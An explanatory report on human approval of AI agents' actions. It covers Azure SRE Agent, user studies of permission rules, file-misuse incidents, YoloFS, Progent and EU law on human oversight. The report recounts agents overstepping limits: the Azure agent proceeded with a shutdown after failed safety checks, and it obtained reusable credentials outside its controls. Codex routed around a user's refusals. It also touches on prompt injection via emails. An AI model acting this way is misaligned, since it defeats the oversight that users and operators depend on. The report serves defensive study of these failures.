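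The user also has information that the reviewer lacks. Anthropic's reviewer fails most often when it has to judge whether the user agreed to something, and the user can answer that question directly. But asking helps only if the user reads the request. Users may pay more attention to a few requests a week about serious actions than to 50 requests an hour, but the testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which suggests that making requests rare may not be enough.

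Claude Code users can require their own approval for chosen commands and leave the rest to auto mode. These rules run before the automatic reviewer, so the reviewer cannot approve those commands in the user's place. But the rules compare the text of commands, so a rule for publishing code may not match the same operation written in an unusual form. A restriction on the account itself, such as a protected branch on GitHub, applies regardless of how the agent writes the command.

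Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has direct access to live systems and investigates and repairs problems in the company's Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. According to *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft, the agent can read information freely but needs a person's approval to change anything, and the system blocks deletions completely.

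For example, an engineer may ask the agent to fix a faulty setting. The agent prepares a plan but cannot carry it out until an administrator approves it. Microsoft's guide to user roles shows that the engineer and the administrator can be different people. Separating the roles applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, because the person who wants the problem fixed quickly cannot also approve the fix.

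### How the Azure agent acted without approval

Approval did not prevent one of the agent's early mistakes. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines and releasing their hardware. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent should have stopped. It went ahead because a similar shutdown in its memory had been safe. The approval policy did not cover the path the action took, so nobody had the chance to refuse it.

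In another early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential had expired, so it rebuilt the login process from its own source code and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials for later use. The researcher had approved what looked like an ordinary login, but the agent used it to obtain its own access outside the system meant to control it.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's commands now run in a separate virtual machine without real credentials. Outside software adds the credential, as with GitHub's proxy. In Microsoft's design, it does so for a single request, and only after checking the destination and the operation. A mistaken approval therefore does not leave the agent with a credential it can reuse. By contrast, Claude Code's option to stop asking about a type of command can let one quick answer authorize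 every similar command in future sessions.

Mehta and Agarwal consider their approval rule safe but too crude, because it treats every change alike. Restarting an unused test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. They are building an automatic reviewer that scores each proposal by its operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and a person would decide on the rest. The reviewer would have counted the failed safety checks against the shutdown, even though the command itself was permitted. Mehta and Agarwal describe the reviewer as the least settled part of their design and give no test results.

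The product's settings are also less strict than the rule in their article. According to Microsoft's guide to run modes, customers choose between Review, in which the agent waits for approval, and Autonomous, in which it acts at once. Review is the general default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. A customer who wants approval for production incidents, as Microsoft recommends, has to check this setting for each plan.

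Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for changes to Azure. It can email colleagues or post messages to them without approval unless the customer adds other controls. Someone who approves every restart may wrongly assume that the agent can do nothing on its own. An email to the wrong recipient is as hard to undo as many changes that need approval.

Microsoft advises new customers to start in Review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then let it act alone in the kinds of cases they consistently approve. This is sensible if administrators have examined the proposals, but approval fatigue also produces consistent approval. Before removing the approval step, a customer could check the outcomes of a sample of approved actions, or include a few proposals that an administrator ought to reject.

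## How users grant permissions: an experiment, two surveys and 290 failure reports

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules that users write in advance, like Claude Code's allow and deny rules, protect them from an agent that does more than they asked. In this test, the rules worked less well than approving every action separately. Such rules seem likely to relieve approval fatigue, because users decide once instead of answering the same question all day.

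### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry, and analyzed the sessions of 113 of them. Each person supervised an assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The script contained no attacker.

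Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approval of each action (34 people).** They allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excess actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

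The automated reviewer had less power than the one in Claude Code because it could not block anything itself. A person made the final decision on every excess action in the first two groups.

| Average per participant | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts shown | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

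The assistant was allowed to complete 94.1% of the required actions when people approved each one, and 96.9% with automated review. The rate was also high with standing rules, so none of the arrangements achieved its result by blocking nearly everything.

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules were also 13 seconds faster than approving each action, but this difference could be due to chance. Writing the rules took about 31 of the 129 seconds, and Yan expects this advantage to grow with longer use because people write the rules only once.

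Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the design. These added people do not explain the result, though. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people with standing rules, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was 25 points.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 excess actions to participants for approval, and they approved 133. Another 15 excess actions ran automatically. Participants therefore explicitly approved nine in ten of the excess actions that went through.

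This group also approved each excess action more often than the other two groups did when a prompt appeared:

| Excess action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
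| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information did not get the request to read messages, so a more permissive group answered it. But the 39.6% in the first table covers everyone in the group, including those whose rules blocked an action automatically, and is still the lowest of the three.

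Some approvals may also have been sensible. Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, probably because it seemed useful, but Yan counts any action the task did not require as excess, even if the user welcomed it. Without the airport call, the approval rates are 32% for people asked to approve each action and 61% for people with standing rules, so the gap does not depend on that call.

Participants' earlier answers suggest that many of the approvals did not reflect settled preferences. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. Some people in the standing-rules group answered "never" but later wrote an "ask" rule, and they approved 24 of the 56 matching requests. They may have reconsidered each case, or they may have found a specific request easier to approve than a general one. The study cannot separate these explanations. Participants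 felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

Everyone saw the same 18 actions, so the comparison between arrangements is fair. But no real money or data was at stake, and more than a third of the actions were excessive by design, so the share that got through does not estimate how often agents harm their users.

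### Grouping actions by consequence

Yan chose the four categories so that people could write rules without understanding tool names. The categories are based on what an action does, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. One rule about spending can then cover a taxi app, an airline and a shop.

The drawback is that a category can include both wanted and unwanted actions. The $35 airport ride that the user had requested and the $25 lounge pass both counted as spending. "Ask" was a reasonable choice for spending because a "never" rule would have blocked the ride and an automatic rule would have let the agent buy the pass. This reasoning is a weaker explanation for why 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action in the script was excessive, though they could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

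The categories did not separate reversible actions from permanent ones. "Delete something" covered both moving an advertisement to the trash, which a user can undo, and permanently deleting a timesheet. Earlier research on phone agents, which Yan adapted, had classified actions by both reversibility and impact. Yan suggests letting users cancel a reversible action during a short countdown before it starts, or undo it afterwards. Users would then get fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would concern permanent changes.

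A working product would also need software to sort tools into the categories. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and tested it separately, because the experiment used fixed categories that Yan had checked. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels for what a tool does fully matched human reviewers' labels in 69% of cases. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

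### Developers check code more closely than actions

Yan's participants had no professional software background, so experienced users might do better. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, which is not reliably different.

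The 61% is the share of people who answered "often" or "very often" for at least one of the survey's seven kinds of action, not the share of approvals. Across all respondents, the share for a single kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, since a developer does not need to study a familiar, low-risk command every time. Wu and colleagues did not ask which actions people had already put on an allowlist.

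Code is easier to check than actions because developers can read a diff, which shows the changed lines, after the agent has finished and return to it later. To approve an action, they have to predict its effects in the middle of a task, and some of those effects never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs reported that they less often approved four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

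Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, and reading about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. But the result does not support the idea that warnings alone will make people read permission prompts.

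### What people believed they were granting

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Eight of those surveyed had not noticed agents asking for permission, and the other 107 answered questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The interviews suggest that people's confidence was mostly about the results they could see. One interviewee knew little about what happened "under the hood" and could judge only the output.

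The survey also asked what made people more or less willing to grant a request:

| Response | Kind of request or condition | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | User trusts the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
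| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator rights over the computer | 56.1% |

Nearly all users are comfortable with read-only access, which is reasonable if they are worried about damage to files but not if they are worried about leaks. In the GitLost case, the agent only had to read a private file and post a comment to leak it. Users may also let an agent read a folder that contains a password, even if they would never knowingly share that password.

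Several interviewees had granted more than they meant to. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which was outside the task but within its permissions. Another refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued in some other way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of a whole approach, so that a user could forbid anything that requires a password rather than just one attempt to open the password file.

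About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. The 48% figure may be too high, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against systems that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because these systems could turn approvals given out of fatigue into lasting permissions.

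Both surveys asked volunteers to describe their own habits. The answers are good evidence of what people consider when they grant access, but they cannot show how often those people allow something harmful.

### 290 reports of file misuse

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and others from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated harm.

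Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42% of these cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Of the cases where the report said whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported failures. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no prompt could have stopped the action. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. These two groups overlap, and most failures had several causes. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 failures, and faults in the software around it contributed to 218.

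The failure reports establish that each kind of failure happens and show how one leads to another. For example, frequent prompts push people to turn on automatic approval, and then nothing stops an ordinary mistake by the model. The counts do not mean that user review causes 36% of the harm agents do. People post about lost files but rarely about a prompt that saved them, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. Popular products and those with public issue pages will also appear more often.

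### How one short command can authorize unseen code

One of the reports concerned a permission prompt for `python3 setup.py`, a command that runs the Python code in the file setup.py. The prompt shows the file's name but not its contents, so a user who approves the command approves everything in the file. The code may be long, may start other programs, and may have changed since the user last looked.

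The hidden code can be several steps away from the command the user approves. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which builds a program written in Rust. The program may depend on a stranger's package, and that package may include a script that runs during the build. A malicious script can read the user's login keys, although neither the user nor the agent chose to open them. In Miller's terms, the user has granted permission for one command, but the authority that comes with it depends on code that neither of them has read.

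A longer permission prompt is not necessarily clearer. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex proposed a script with error handling and a search to confirm the change. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command the script used. Accepting would have allowed the same command to edit any other file.

Zhong and colleagues argue that prompts should concern files instead of commands, and built YoloFS, a file system that works this way. YoloFS lets a command run but keeps the command's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS pauses a program that tries to open a protected file and asks the user about that file by name.

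The YoloFS evaluation included 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also destroyed or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It treated the changes as normal in the remaining three, so a user would have had to spot them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without lowering the success rate. Codex also averaged 0.4, because its sandbox let most of the work run without a prompt.

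The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and reviewing many changed files would be harder. YoloFS also can't recall an email or reverse a payment. For damage to files, though, it lets users review a list of changes instead of having to predict them, which is closer to the checking that developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they already did.

### Progent: rules about a tool's arguments

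Many users of coding agents write their rules in an instruction file that the model reads, which is a weak form of control. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the software. In 56 of the 290 failure reports, the agent failed to follow an instruction.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave enforcement to ordinary software instead. One rule from their main example, in simplified form, is:

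```
allow send_slack_msg when to = alice
```

In the example, the agent may send any text through Slack, but only to the user's own account, "alice". Before each tool call, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls and then the rules that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule.

The language model that writes the rules also revises them as the agent learns more. In the example, the user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email says. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent messages, to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and using Slack. These rules need approval because they widen the agent's permissions. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to "alice", which takes effect immediately.

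Whether a change widens permissions is a question of logic, so no model has to judge it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent checks this with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow but the old one would not. If an injected email causes the model to propose a rule that allows writing to a stranger, the solver finds such a call and the change has to wait for approval.

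When Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without it and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, software automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user, so the protection came mostly from the rules. On AgentDojo, the initial rules without later changes reduced successful attacks to 2.5%.

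No attack on AgentDojo succeeded with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the excess actions that their own rules sent to them for approval, so the results with automatic approval are a better guide for ordinary users. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo widened permissions, so users would at least be asked few questions.

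Conditions on arguments could also solve the problem with Yan's spending category. A rule could allow a $35 payment to the ride company but block the lounge pass, but nobody has tested Progent on that kind of excess. Its benchmarks contain attackers, and its design assumes a request clear enough for a model to derive narrow rules from it. Progent also cannot stop harm from actions the rules allow, such as booking a worse hotel because of a manipulated review.

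Rules about a tool's arguments work best when the tool does one thing, like sending a message. A shell tool takes a whole command as its argument, so a Progent rule that allows `python3 setup.py` doesn't check what the script does. A sandbox or a file system like YoloFS has to limit that.

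## European law: when a person must decide

Companies and users usually choose which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. European Union law removes that choice for some decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

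### What Article 14 requires

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the act lists sensitive fields, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

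Suppose an employer uses an agent to read job applications and score each candidate from 0 to 100. The table applies Article 14's list to the recruiter who oversees the agent.

| The overseer must be able to | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | The recruiter knows that the agent misjudges career breaks, and notices if scores suddenly drop |
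| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The recruiter knows that a precise-looking score can discourage a second look |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether 70 is a probability, a rank or something else |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | The recruiter can interview a candidate who scored 20 |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the agent before it sends more rejections |

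None of this requires a person to approve each result. Article 14 would allow the agent to reject candidates by itself while a recruiter monitored it and could step in.

The act also imposes only a modest duty on over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but the article sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. A warning on the screen may not be enough, because the article's first paragraph requires a design that people can oversee "effectively", and a warning that everyone ignores does not achieve this.

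### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

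If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must confirm the match before staff can turn the visitor away. The two people need not be independent of the company or of each other. The AI Act's explanatory note, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator.

A second check can help a great deal if the two people make unrelated mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both would confirm only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). The stadium would also miss more real matches, because if each person recognizes 90% of these, both would confirm only 81%. But two guards looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, which makes the second check much less useful. The word "separately" at least suggests that the second guard should not just endorse the first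 one's answer.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Even so, the exception covers some of the uses where a false match can do the most harm, for example by leading to an arrest.

### The new dates

Article 14 would have applied to the Annex III fields from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amendment postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

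| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Used in an Annex III field, such as hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 for years, although replacing the agent's underlying model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

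### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it concerns decisions rather than system design. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's explanatory notes give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

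The article allows such a decision in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an organization relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A human then gets involved only after the decision, and only if somebody asks. The limits on automated decisions are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

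In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle. An organization breaks it by making a forbidden decision, even if the person affected never objects.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the court calls OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

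The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision. The judges went through Article 22's three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
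2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, so this condition was met.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score was itself a decision under Article 22 because the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA may produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one, and it had already expressed serious doubts.

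The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring to OQ under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In Miller's terms, SCHUFA had no permission to refuse anyone a loan, but its scores gave it much of the authority to do so. The court looked at that authority, so a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by leaving the formal decision to somebody else at a later step.

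### A nominal person at the end of a pipeline

Suppose the hiring agent belongs to an outside company, which sends the agent's scores to the employer. The employer's recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60 without opening their applications. The recruiter formally makes each rejection, but the score determines it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company's scoring could itself be the decision, and the recruiter's later click would not make the scoring less automated.

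The judgment sets no percentage at which a recipient starts to draw strongly on a score. In *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the law firm TLT concludes that a credit agency would escape the prohibition if lenders gave its scores little weight, and expects agencies to ask lenders for assurances that they do so. Such an assurance is weak evidence if the lender's records show that the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

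If the employer runs the agent itself, the main question is whether the recruiter has a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role, and somebody who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who reads the applications and can overrule the agent would meet this standard, but one who sees only the scores would not.

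What the recruiter read, how long the review took and what happened in doubtful cases are better evidence of whether the recruiter made the decision than how often the recruiter agreed with the agent. Frequent agreement may just mean that the agent is accurate.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this proposal. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states had agreed their position and would next negotiate the final law. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

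### Can required review become a formality?

A law can require human review but cannot easily make the reviewer pay attention. Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although they could have refused. A recruiter who must confirm hundreds of scores a day may do no better. The employer could then show that a person had reviewed every rejection, but the review would give candidates little protection.

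How authorities check compliance will matter a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the hiring agent has a stop button and that the recruiter has attended a course. To find out whether the recruiter catches mistakes, someone would have to include applications with scores known to be wrong and count how many the recruiter corrects. Checklists are much cheaper, so there is an obvious risk that they become the norm.

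Defenders of these laws can reply that a reviewer who only clicks "confirm" does not satisfy them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that oversight depends on these conditions and is not meant to cover every problem. An employer that punishes recruiters for overruling the agent has not given them real authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, but an employer that allows ten seconds per application can hardly claim to support its reviewers.

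This reply is a convincing reading of the law but a less convincing prediction, because nobody yet knows how authorities will enforce duties that do not apply until December 2027. Training may also achieve less than the law assumes, since Anthropic's testers did poorly despite being professionals. Authority and time seem easier to verify, because an inspector can check whether recruiters have ever overruled the agent, what happened to them afterwards and how many cases they handle an hour.

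The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union says the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on small ones.

### Which agents fall outside these rules

Most agents that work on software fall outside both articles. The AI Act does not treat a system as high-risk just because it acts on its own. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that inspection bodies use to describe their expertise.

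| Agent's task | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bug reports | Outside | Outside |
| Writing, testing or publishing code | Outside | Outside |
| Restarting cloud servers | Usually outside | Outside |
| Deciding on customers' refunds | Outside | Unclear |
| Scoring job applicants | Inside | Inside, unless a person has real influence on the result |
| Identifying people remotely by their faces | Inside, usually with the two-person rule | Depends on what follows the match |

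The server agent comes closer to being covered than the coding agents because critical infrastructure is one of the Annex III fields. That category covers safety components, which the amendment limits to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. An agent that only makes a service more efficient is not a safety component, even if its mistakes could interrupt that service.

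It is unclear whether a person must decide on refunds, because a refusal may affect a customer's legal rights. Wrongly refusing a $150 refund affects those rights more than declining to give a voluntary discount, though both sums are small.

Some agents in sensitive fields are also exempt from the high-risk rules. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes that a provider can classify a system as not high-risk if it performs only narrow or administrative tasks. An agent that converts job applications into a common format might qualify. The scoring agent would not, because the act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

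If an agent outside both articles handles personal data, the GDPR's general principles still apply. The organization may use only the data it needs for its purpose and must keep that data secure. These requirements resemble least privilege, and they apply to a refund agent that reads customers' emails even if no law requires a person to approve its refunds. Neither article requires a person to approve the actions of an agent that deletes a company's own database or publishes a faulty release, however expensive the mistake.
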